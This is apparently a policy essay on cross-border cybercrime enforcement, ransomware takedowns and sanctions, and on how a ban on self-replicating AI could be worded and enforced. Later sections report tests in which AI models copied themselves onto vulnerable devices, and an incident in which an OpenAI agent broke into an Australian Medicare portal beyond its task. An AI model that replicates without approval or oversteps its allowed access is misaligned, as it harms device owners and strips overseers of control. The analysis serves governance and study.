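By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN convention and three had ratified it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification (United Nations treaty record), so it does not yet bind anyone. Kazakhstan may be next, since its parliament approved ratification on 25 November (Zakon.kz).

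Countries have been signing quickly as the 31 December 2026 deadline approaches. The United Nations listed 79 signatories in July. Britain, Australia, Canada and about two-thirds of EU countries have signed, but the United States has not. Ukraine stayed out of the negotiations for political reasons, and Just Security reports that many observers saw the treaty as a Russian Trojan horse.

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed it. Kommersant reports that Russia objected that foreign police could operate across borders without the consent of local authorities. The disputed provision, Article 32, lets investigators obtain data stored in another member state if someone with the right to disclose it agrees. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the convention's committee, has maintained that Russia misread the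 article.

Russia then proposed a UN treaty and signed the resulting convention in Hanoi in October 2025, but has not ratified it. An official of the Prosecutor General's Office said in October 2026 that the internal procedures were still under way, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). Meduza reported in August that the government planned to send the convention to parliament by the end of the year, with reservations whose content was not yet known. If a reservation excludes Article 63's procedure, Russia will be in the same position as the first three parties.

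Russia also wants a wider treaty. Talks on a supplementary protocol begin in January 2027, ComNews reports. The Russian draft covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, and has a catch-all clause for other harmful acts committed through computers, according to Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026). China's proposal would criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences. None of these additions would help C's hospitals, because the existing convention already covers hacking and malware.

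### The human-rights objections

Human Rights Watch's *New UN Cybercrime Treaty Primed for Abuse* (2024) urges states not to ratify the convention. Its main objection is that the convention obliges them to create broad surveillance powers and to cooperate on many crimes that have nothing to do with hacking. Articles 29 and 30 do require powers to intercept communications in real time, and Article 35 extends cooperation on electronic evidence to any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes criticism with five years in prison could therefore ask another for a critic's messages.

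Supporters reply that the powers come with limits. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) cites independent oversight, effective remedies and states' existing duties under international law. It also stresses practical benefits, including a 24-hour network of contact points and a procedure for preserving data while a formal request is pending. The European Commission, in a document on the Austrian Parliament's website, argues that the treaty gives the EU a basis for cooperating with many countries with which it has no agreement. Article 37 allows a state to refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

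These safeguards protect people best when the requested government wants to use them. Germany can refuse to help Russia pursue a dissident in Berlin, but Belarus may not want to refuse if the dissident is there. The same discretion lets a hostile government reject a genuine ransomware case by calling it political. Narrower grounds for refusal would make safe havens harder to defend, but would also leave more dissidents unprotected.

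The two sides disagree partly about who will monitor the treaty. Anjum and Abdalla report that in January 2026, states failed to agree on whether and how outside organisations could take part in the meetings that will review it. Some proposals would bar critics from naming particular countries at those meetings, which would make abuses harder to challenge.

### Did the Budapest Convention reduce attacks?

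The best-known attempt to measure the effect of a cybercrime treaty is a 2017 study by Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang. They examined distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a target with traffic until it stops working, recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Countries brought the Budapest Convention into force at different times, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after, and between countries that were enforcing it and those that were not.

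Researchers looked at attacks with randomly forged sender addresses. A victim's computer replies to those addresses, and some of the replies reach unused internet addresses that the researchers monitor. If they monitored one address in 256, the chance of missing an attack that produced 1,000 replies would be (255/256)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. This method counts attacks that nobody reported to the police, but it misses those that do not forge addresses at random.

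Enforcing the convention reduced attacks on a country by an estimated 11.8% at least, but there was no similar effect in countries that had joined with a reservation on international cooperation. This suggests that attackers responded to the prospect of police working together and paid little attention to new criminal offences. Alternatively, governments that accepted full cooperation may also have been spending more on their police at the time.

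The study also found that some attacks moved to countries that were not enforcing the convention, which makes the main estimate harder to interpret. In a hypothetical example, members and non-members each begin with 1,000 attacks, and 60 then move from members to non-members. Members now have 940 attacks, about 11% fewer than the 1,060 in non-members (940 ÷ 1,060 = 0.887). The treaty would have protected its members by shifting attacks to other countries, without reducing the total.

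Data from 2004 to 2008 cannot show how much a treaty would reduce ransomware today. Denial-of-service attacks then were often cheap acts of vandalism or extortion, and a small increase in risk might have deterred an attacker. A ransomware affiliate can now earn millions in cryptocurrency, which barely existed in 2008. The finding on reservations is more useful because it gives some reason to doubt that Russia's ratification would deter anyone if Russia reserved the right not to cooperate.

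### Why a server's location matters

A gang whose leaders live in Russia often has equipment elsewhere. The malware on victims' computers usually connects first to relay servers, which pass messages to a hidden main server. Gangs like to rent relays in countries such as the Netherlands and Germany, where connections are fast and traffic looks ordinary. They can keep the main server at home with a bulletproof host, which is a company that knowingly ignores abuse complaints and police requests.

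If a relay is in Amsterdam, Dutch police can get a court order, enter the data centre, copy the disks and switch the machine off. The copy may reveal customers, payments and the address of the next server. If that server is in St Petersburg, a Dutch order has no force. The police can cut some of the routes to it, such as by taking over a web address whose registry is in a cooperating country, but the machine and its data remain intact. The gang can rent new relays and connect them to the same server.

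The effect of a seizure depends on how quickly the gang can rebuild. If it works for u months between police operations and needs d months to recover from each, then

share of time out of action = d ÷ (d + u)

If a gang needs two months to rebuild each time police strike, it loses about 17% of its time when they strike after every ten months of work. It would lose a third if they struck after every four. A backup in the haven shortens the rebuilding time, though stolen records and lost trust can lengthen it.

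### The LockBit takedown

The operation against LockBit in February 2024 was designed to damage trust as well as equipment. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) led it, with the FBI, Europol and police from several other countries. Investigators first gained secret access to the group's systems. On 19 February they took control of the site where LockBit published stolen data and of the panel that affiliates used to run attacks. They took down 34 servers in Europe, the United States and Australia and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Police in Poland and Ukraine arrested two people.

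The NCA then replaced the countdowns on LockBit's website to the release of victims' files with countdowns to revelations about the group. Affiliates who logged in saw a message saying that the police had their details. The servers also held data from victims who had paid for its deletion, which showed future victims that they could not rely on LockBit's promise to delete data. Investigators also recovered decryption keys, and by June the FBI had more than 7,000 to offer victims.

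LockBit opened a new site within five days. Its administrator claimed that the police had used a flaw in outdated software and that backups on other servers were untouched. The security company Trend Micro found that many of the victims on the new site were old ones, which suggests the group was trying to look busier than it was.

In May the British, American and Australian governments named Dmitry Khoroshev as LockBit's leader and imposed sanctions on him. The NCA said that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The agency was reporting on its own success, but the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis also estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% from the first half of 2024 to the second.

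LockBit released a fifth version of its ransomware in September 2025, with Khoroshev still free in Russia. But it had lost its dominant position for well over a year, longer than it would have taken to replace 34 servers. Exposure probably did more damage than the loss of the servers, since affiliates could work instead with competitors whose records the police had not read.

Many LockBit affiliates moved to its competitors. RansomHub, which appeared the month of the takedown, became one of the most active groups of 2024 by offering affiliates 90% of each ransom. When it went offline in April 2025, many of its affiliates seem to have moved to Qilin. The fall in LockBit's attacks therefore overstates the benefit to hospitals and companies, much as displacement complicates the results for the Budapest Convention.

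### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates, targets an earlier stage. Many intrusions begin with a dropper, a small program that arrives by email or from a malicious website and installs other malware. Dropper operators sell access to infected computers, including to ransomware affiliates, so disabling one dropper can disrupt several gangs at once.

Each round followed roughly the same steps. Police and security companies mapped the servers, identified the people behind them where they could, and obtained court orders in every country that had equipment. They seized servers and web addresses within a few days of one another, leaving operators little time to move. In some cases they redirected infected computers to machines under police control. Finally, they published names and taunting videos, and invited customers to get in touch.

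| Round | Main targets | Servers taken down or disrupted | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, Trickbot, SystemBC | More than 100 | Four arrests, in Ukraine and Armenia |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, DanaBot, Latrodectus, Bumblebee, Trickbot and others | About 300 | International arrest warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,000 | One arrest, in Greece |

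Several of the targeted malware operations returned or were replaced. Police targeted Bumblebee and Trickbot in both of the first two rounds, and researchers had found Bumblebee in new infections by October 2024. The FBI had already dismantled Qakbot in August 2023 by taking over its network and removing the malware from infected computers, but it arrested nobody. IcedID faded, but Latrodectus, which researchers think the same developers wrote, took over much of its business and became a target a year later. DanaBot returned with a new version in November 2025, six months after police seized its servers.

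Other effects lasted longer. SmokeLoader's servers contained a customer database, and in April 2025 police announced that they had used it to search homes, question customers and make arrests. Renting another server could not reverse those actions for a customer in France or the Netherlands. Those police forces still could not reach the Russian suspects, although Russia acted against some of the services Western police had targeted, such as Cryptex.

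### Sanctions on hosts and people

Sanctions can disrupt a hosting company that foreign police cannot raid. When the US Treasury puts a company on its sanctions list, it freezes any assets the company has in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with it. Banks, network providers and data centres in other countries often drop the company too, because they want to keep American customers. A Russian owner stays free but has to find new suppliers, often at higher prices.

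Zservers, a company based in the Siberian city of Barnaul, rented servers to LockBit affiliates. In 2022, Canadian police searched an affiliate's home and found a laptop connected to a Zservers IP address. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on the company, and the United States and Britain also sanctioned individuals who worked for it. Dutch police then seized 127 of its servers. They could do this because the servers were in Amsterdam, but the company's managers were still in Russia.

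The United States next sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host whose executives had been arrested in Moscow that April, on 1 July 2025. Within weeks, researchers saw blocks of Aeza's internet addresses move to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, where setting up a company then cost about £50. The United States and Britain did not sanction Hypercore until November, so the move gave Aeza more than four months of cover at very little cost. They sanctioned Media Land, another large bulletproof host in St Petersburg, at the same time. The US Treasury also sanctioned companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it accused of helping Aeza.

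A hosting company can move its operations before sanctions take effect. The EU sanctioned Stark Industries in May 2025, but Recorded Future found that the company had already begun to shift its network resources after news of the planned sanctions leaked. Sanctions work better when governments act on the same day against the suppliers and network addresses in their own territory, because the company then has less time to reroute its customers.

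Sanctions on cybercriminals work mainly by discouraging their victims from paying. An American company that pays a ransom to a sanctioned person can face a civil penalty even if it did not know who was behind the attack. After the Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp in December 2019, many negotiators and insurers refused to handle payments to it. The gang responded by renaming its ransomware several times, and according to the security company Mandiant, some members eventually used LockBit, which was not then under sanctions. Sanctioning Khoroshev made paying LockBit legally risky too, because the money might reach him.

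Sanctions place part of the burden on victims. A hospital that cannot restore its records may have to choose between risking patients' safety and paying a ransom that could bring a penalty. Supporters answer that each payment finances attacks on other hospitals, and that American authorities treat prompt reporting to the police as a strong reason for leniency. The pressure also depends on victims learning who attacked them, which groups try to prevent by changing their names.

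Payment services in the haven have been just as hard to close for good. The United States imposed sanctions on the Moscow-linked cryptocurrency exchange Garantex in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web addresses and servers. Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, froze about $28 million held by Garantex and did not need Russia's permission to do so. Former customers were soon using a successor called Grinex.

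### Attacks and payments before and after

Total payments to extortionists are a better measure of whether takedowns work than what happened to LockBit. If takedowns only moved criminals from one gang to another, the named gang would shrink but total income would stay the same. Chainalysis estimates total payments by identifying extortionists' cryptocurrency wallets and adding up what those wallets receive.

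| Year | Estimated ransomware payments | Main police action |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | Hive and Qakbot networks dismantled |
| 2024 | $892 million | LockBit takedown; first round of Endgame |
| 2025 | $820 million | Two more rounds of Endgame; sanctions on hosts |

Payments fell by 29% in 2024 and by another 8% in 2025, but the second fall may disappear when the data are revised. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $814 million, then raised it by almost 10% as it identified more wallets. A similar revision would lift the 2025 total to about $899 million, slightly above the revised 2024 total. No full-year total for 2026 exists yet.

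Total payments fell by 8% in 2025, but the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by about half. Gangs therefore received about 39% less per claimed victim (0.92 ÷ 1.5 = 0.61). This is a rough measure, because gangs can invent victims and those who pay quickly may never appear on a website. But it is consistent with a report from Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists, that 23% of its clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 85% in early 2019.

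Police action is one of several possible reasons for the fall in ransom payments. The share of victims who pay had been falling since 2019, well before Endgame, as companies improved their backups and became less willing to trust criminals' promises. In early 2024 an American health company, Change Healthcare, paid $22 million to the gang ALPHV, whose leaders kept the money and vanished. A second gang then demanded payment for the same data. This may have done as much to discourage other victims from paying as anything the NCA published. Total payments had also fallen steeply in 2022 and then risen to a record in 2023, so a fall over one year can easily reverse.

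The timing suggests that the takedowns had some effect. Ransomware payments in the first half of 2024 were close to those of a year earlier, then fell in the second half, after the operations against LockBit and the malware droppers. The market also became more fragmented, with many smaller groups that had less experience and less of a reputation for keeping their word. Nobody can say how much of the $358 million fall between 2023 and 2024 was due to the police, because we can't observe what payments would have been if LockBit had kept its servers.

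## What would a ban on self-replicating AI prohibit, and whom could it reach?

Police could take LockBit's servers offline and name its leader, but they could not arrest him in Russia. A ban on self-replicating AI would be hard to enforce for the same reason if the person who broke it lived in a safe haven. A self-replicating AI system can obtain computing resources and start working copies of itself without human approval. Conficker also spread between computers without help, but only by methods its programmers had given it, whereas an AI system might work out for itself how to break into an unfamiliar device.

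No treaty bans such systems, and the existing proposals would prohibit different things.

### Building, releasing and copying

A ban could apply when someone builds a system able to copy itself, when someone releases it, or when it copies itself without approval. A programmer in state A who trained such a system and kept it in a sealed laboratory would break a ban on building it, but not a ban on releasing it. Putting it online for anyone to use would break both. A ban on unapproved copying would not apply until the system had started a copy of itself, perhaps on a hospital's computer in another state.

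The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, produced an early proposal for such a ban in Beijing in March 2024. Its 24 signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that is "able to copy or improve itself" without a person's explicit approval and help. The word "able" makes this a ban on building the capability. The ban is also very broad because it covers a system that creates new AI systems as capable as itself, even if it never makes an exact copy.

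The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has more than 300 prominent signatories. They want governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, but the text does not name any. The campaign gives examples on its website without endorsing any of them. One would prohibit the "development and deployment" of systems that can replicate without explicit human authorisation. An earlier version, quoted in *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, covered only deployment, so the campaign has since extended it to companies that build such a system but never deploy it.

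In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, published a declaration that AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate". Hardin (2026) says the declaration's backers include faith groups, labour unions and conservative media figures. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour to prohibit, which would leave the capability itself lawful.

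| Proposal | Wording | What it would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, 2024 | "able to copy or improve itself" | Building |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" | Unapproved copying |
| Global Call's example, earlier version | "deployment" | Release |
| Global Call's example, by mid-2026 | "development and deployment" | Building and release |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | "designed so that they can self-replicate" | Building on purpose |

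Each wording leaves a gap. Under the Future of Life Institute's wording, a company could argue that it never designed its model to replicate, and that the ability came with general programming skill. Neither IDAIS nor the Global Call's example specifies whose approval counts, so a criminal who orders an AI system to spread through other people's computers has given it explicit human approval. Ordinary hacking law would still apply to him, but a ban on replication should also cover the person most likely to misuse it. Requiring permission from the owner of every computer involved would close the second gap. The rule would also have to allow for cloud services that automatically start extra copies of a program when demand rises, under a general permission that an engineer gave months before.

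A ban on the capability would also have to specify a test and the score that counts as a breach, because the same system may copy itself easily onto an unprotected computer and fail on a well-defended one. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the Global Call's lead organisers, told a critic online that the exact wording was "pretty finicky" and had to come from a dedicated negotiation. That is reasonable for a campaign, but it means the signatories have not agreed on what they want to ban.

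### What existing rules prohibit

Negotiators can find little to copy in national law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, bills, strategies and official guidance in places including the EU, Britain, India and Brazil. It did not cover Russia, or the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern how people use AI, 24 what a system can do and 13 harmful results. Only about a fifth of the 24 capability prohibitions are legally binding, and none of the 127 sets a capability threshold.

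The survey found rules against loss of human control in four forms. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. Indian guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and an EU code commits companies not to proceed in certain circumstances. Only the fourth, an assessment framework in New South Wales, Australia, mentions limits on self-replication. It is mandatory for New South Wales government agencies, so it affects what a department in Sydney may use, but it would not bind a developer in state A.

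Many breaches could also go unnoticed, because 56% of the prohibitions don't indicate who would detect them. The proportion is higher among absolute bans, at 27 of 39. Most of the rules that do address detection rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, and only 14% of them, or about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor. Schwab and colleagues recorded what the documents provide for, not what happens in practice. They also excluded defence and national security, so an intelligence service may be watching for self-replicating AI under unpublished rules.

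If C made it a crime to build self-replicating AI and A did not, C's request to extradite the programmer would fail for lack of dual criminality. C would have a better case once copies of the AI had broken into its hospitals' computers, since most countries already punish hacking, but by then the ban would have failed to prevent the harm.

### What current systems can do

Whether a ban on building would come in time depends on how close existing systems are to being able to self-replicate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that success rates on the component tasks of replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, in controlled settings. In early tests, seven leading models were better at obtaining computing power than at copying themselves onto it and keeping access. The institute cautions that a system could pass every component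 task and still be unable to replicate from start to finish.

If replication took five independent steps and a system succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all five in about 8% of attempts (0.6⁵). At 90% per step, it would complete all five in about 59%. Even an 8% success rate could be enough for a system that can keep trying, because only one attempt has to work.

Other researchers have tested the whole process. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai in which researchers told models to copy themselves. A model from Meta made a working copy in 50% of ten trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90%. In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported a success rate of 81% with a newer model on deliberately vulnerable computers, according to the blog Live in the Future. Palisade's test was different from Fudan's, so the rates don't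 show whether AI has become better or worse at replicating.

*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the newest results, which the American AI company Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. Anthropic tested whether AI could spread through poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Small models could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models did complete it, though in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security measures. Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

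That date is an extrapolation, and a real network would have some of the defences the tests lacked. None of these experiments shows an AI system spreading by itself outside a test. But they suggest that a ban on building the capability, if it used IDAIS's wording, would cover some existing models. Governments would then have to decide whether to withdraw those models or raise the threshold.

### The developer

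Developers are the easiest targets to find, because training a leading model takes many processors and a large company. Most such companies are in the United States or China. IDAIS wants governments to register the largest models and training runs, and would make developers prove that their systems cannot self-replicate. A regulator could then test a model before release, whereas rules on use and outcomes apply only after someone has misused the model or caused harm.

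But extradition applies only to people. If a company in A builds a prohibited system, C can seek the extradition of its directors, fine any subsidiary in C or exclude its products. Only A can inspect its laboratories and stop the work. Home governments sometimes act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California, where OpenAI is based, sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on those claims.

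Developers' promises are less dependable than law. Live in the Future reports that Anthropic dropped self-replication from its safety thresholds when it rewrote them in early 2026. Z.ai signed the Global Call, but signing did not commit the company to any particular limit. Its GLM-5.2 is one of the models that replicated in Anthropic's simplified tests.

Small models weaken this approach. They need far less computing power to train, so many more developers in many more countries could build them. If small models reach the threshold soon after large ones, as Anthropic expects, registering only the largest training runs will miss them.

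### The person who releases it

The person who releases a self-replicating system may have had no part in building it. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers from training that are needed to run the model. Somebody else can download the weights, modify the model and start the first copy. A ban on release could therefore apply to the company that published the weights, the person who started the copy, or both. Punishing the company for every later misuse would discourage open publication, which many researchers and small businesses rely on. If the ban applied only to the person who started the copy, the police would have to find that person to enforce it.

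Extradition law treats someone suspected of releasing a self-replicating AI like any other cybercrime suspect, so a safe haven could protect him until he travelled abroad. As with the Conficker worm, prosecutors would have to show who released the first copy, and possibly that he knew it would spread. A careless researcher could plausibly say he thought his test was contained.

Arresting a ransomware gang's leader can disrupt its attacks, because someone has to negotiate the ransoms and pay the affiliates. But if a person released a self-replicating system, arresting them would not stop the copies already running. Conficker kept infecting computers for years after its creators had apparently abandoned it. The threat of prison could therefore discourage people from releasing such a system, but it would do little to stop one that had already been released.

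### The running copies

A copy of a self-replicating AI has no nationality, and no state can extradite it or deter it with prison, but it needs processors, electricity and an operator who leaves it running. The operator might be a data centre that rents out servers without checking its customers, or a family that doesn't know its television box is running the copy. Police can order a data centre in their own country to switch off a server, but reaching thousands of families is slower. According to Anthropic, there would be no central point at which to shut down all the copies.

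Authorities would not have to remove every copy at once. If each copy starts g new ones a week on average, and authorities then remove a share q of the total, the number of copies falls only if

(1 + g) × (1 − q) < 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every ten copies start five more each week, so g is 0.5. Authorities would have to remove more than a third of all copies every week to make the number fall. If g were 0.1, removing about 9% would be enough. Anthropic expects replication to be slow, which would help. But in a host state that removes nothing, q is zero, so copies multiply until they run out of suitable devices. They can then also spread back to countries that have removed their own copies.

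The law is also unclear about who has to pay for the harm. Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap": technical systems can show that an AI agent, which acts towards a goal without a person approving each action, had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They leave open whether whoever deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. They propose a registry that links each agent to a responsible person, so they have an interest in presenting the gap as urgent. A registry could help with a company's agents, but someone releasing a self-replicating system illegally would not register it.

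### The Medicare breach

AI can cause harm across borders even between friendly states, and the response can depend heavily on the company responsible, as an incident in Australia shows. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent by asking it to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent did not replicate itself.

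Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and messages that the government released in November. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, but the company did not notify Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw the email the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

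The United States and Australia are allies with an extradition treaty, and neither government was sheltering anyone. OpenAI apologised and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A company with more to hide could have chosen not to send one. A hypothetical self-replicating system that doubled every two weeks would have grown from one copy to about 60 in those 83 days.

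It is also unclear whether anyone committed a crime. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government task force was asked to consider this and whether existing law suits AI. Hacking offences usually require a person to have intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend. If no person had the necessary intent, there is nobody to extradite, even if the United States is willing. Australia could create an offence of negligently letting an AI agent break into computers, but it could not count on extradition unless the United States had an equivalent offence.

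Faster reporting seems achievable. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon as saying that OpenAI now monitors models in real time while training them, and that it told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. Australia is considering making such reports mandatory, which OpenAI supports. But a reporting duty works only if the developer can see what its system does. OpenAI had records to search because it was running the agent itself, while a company that publishes a model's weights cannot see what other people's copies are doing.

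### Would copies spare the host state?

Russia can tolerate ransomware gangs with little harm to itself because most of them avoid Russian victims. If copies of an AI system spread to any poorly secured device they found, they would affect the host state too. Companies there would complain to the police, which often prompts an investigation in Russia. Officials would then have a domestic reason to act.

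That reason may still be too weak. Suppose that removing the copies in a country would prevent harm worth D worldwide, that a share s of this harm would fall on the country itself, and that the work would cost K. A government that cared only about its own losses would act if

s × D > K

If D is $1 billion and K is $50 million, a country that would suffer 10% of the harm saves $100 million by acting, which is more than K. A country that would suffer 2% saves only $20 million, so it does better to do nothing, although the world would gain $1 billion if it acted. A gang that avoids all domestic targets brings s close to zero. Copies that spread at random would raise s, but perhaps not by enough in a small country. Their harm might also be hard to see, since a family is unlikely to call the police about a television box that runs a little slowly.

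Someone who deliberately released a system could try to make it avoid computers in their own country, as ransomware developers do with locale checks. Such protection may not last. Conficker's first version avoided Ukrainian computers, but its second version did not. An AI system might be even less reliable, because it could misjudge a computer's location or fail to follow the restriction, much as OpenAI's agent went beyond its task.

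The host state might also want the copies to keep running. Russia appears to have protected hackers who gave information to its intelligence services, and a government could likewise value a system that collected foreign secrets. But officials can question or threaten a hacker, and can arrest him if he becomes a nuisance, as Russia arrested members of REvil. They may have no such power over software that nobody controls. A government that waits to see whether the copies cause problems at home could find that it can no longer remove them.

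Chinese officials have expressed concern about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American research institute that favours international limits on AI, includes a September 2026 document from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. It describes a self-accelerating trend in AI towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to make better ones. Xi Jinping also agreed publicly with President Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. As its title suggests, the collection concentrates on encouraging statements. None of these statements commits China to switching off copies that harm only foreigners, but they give other governments some reason to think that China would see uncontrolled copies as a danger to itself.

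## How could the ban be enforced in a state that refuses to cooperate?

Suppose that state C and most other states have banned self-replicating AI, and that copies of a banned system are running in state A. A may be sheltering the person who released them, A's own government may have built the system, or A may want to remove the copies but be unable to. C needs a different response in each case. Sanctions might persuade a government that shelters a criminal, but they would only weaken one that already lacks the engineers to clean up its networks.

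C can use some tools without A's consent, such as limiting the AI chips that A can buy or having cloud companies elsewhere check their customers. Other tools, such as inspections, need A's consent. In either case, someone first has to detect the banned activity.

### Why training is easier to observe than a running copy

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model and to run it:

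training ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

running ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token produced

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are fragments of words. A small model with 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them could train the model in five or six days. Running the finished model takes only 16 billion operations per token, which a gaming computer can do many times a second. At four bits per parameter, the weights fill 4 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

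Frontier models, the most capable ones, need very large numbers of chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Chip sales, power use and satellite images can all reveal these buildings. A copy of a small model on a home computer is hard to find because it uses only about as much power as a video game. Copies of the largest models are easier to find because each needs several expensive chips just to run.

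Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, others can use the model without repeating its training, the stage that is easiest to observe. No government can recall the downloaded copies, and adapting one for a new purpose takes far fewer operations than the original training. A state that could never have built a frontier model could therefore still break the ban by using someone else's.

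A developer can guard model weights if they are secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring it closely, because monitoring every copy of a model is otherwise very difficult. This cannot work for published weights. GLM-5.2, which replicated in Anthropic's simplified tests, comes from a company that publishes its models.

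The United States once planned to require licences for exporting the unpublished weights of its most advanced AI models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new American rule removed this requirement in November 2026. The government had never enforced it.

### Counting chips

The same November rule is the most ambitious current attempt to control who uses AI chips abroad. It aims to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from renting computing power they are not allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere in the world will give such a company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Chips already installed in a data centre can also need authorisation if their use changes.

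The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, and the restricted countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives suppliers a reason to ask questions, since staying ignorant does not protect them.

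*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter limit in a draft treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The table shows how long each number of chips would take to reach the treaty's thresholds, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

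| Chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (the draft treaty's limit) | About 7 days | About 2 years |
| 750 H100s (the American licence threshold) | About 4 hours | About 15 days |

A company could stay under the American threshold and still finish, in about two weeks, the largest training run the treaty would allow anyone. The American rule has a different purpose, but this example shows that current controls fall far short of what a ban would need.

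Even the 16-chip limit might not be strict enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, could let many small groups of chips do the work of a large data centre. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in 27 days what now takes them two years. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as chips.

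### Checking what the chips do

Verification requires both finding the chips and checking how they are used, because the same chip can train a prohibited model or answer harmless questions. Scher and Thiergart would begin by tracking chips from the factory, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, they could verify a chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world, although someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses.

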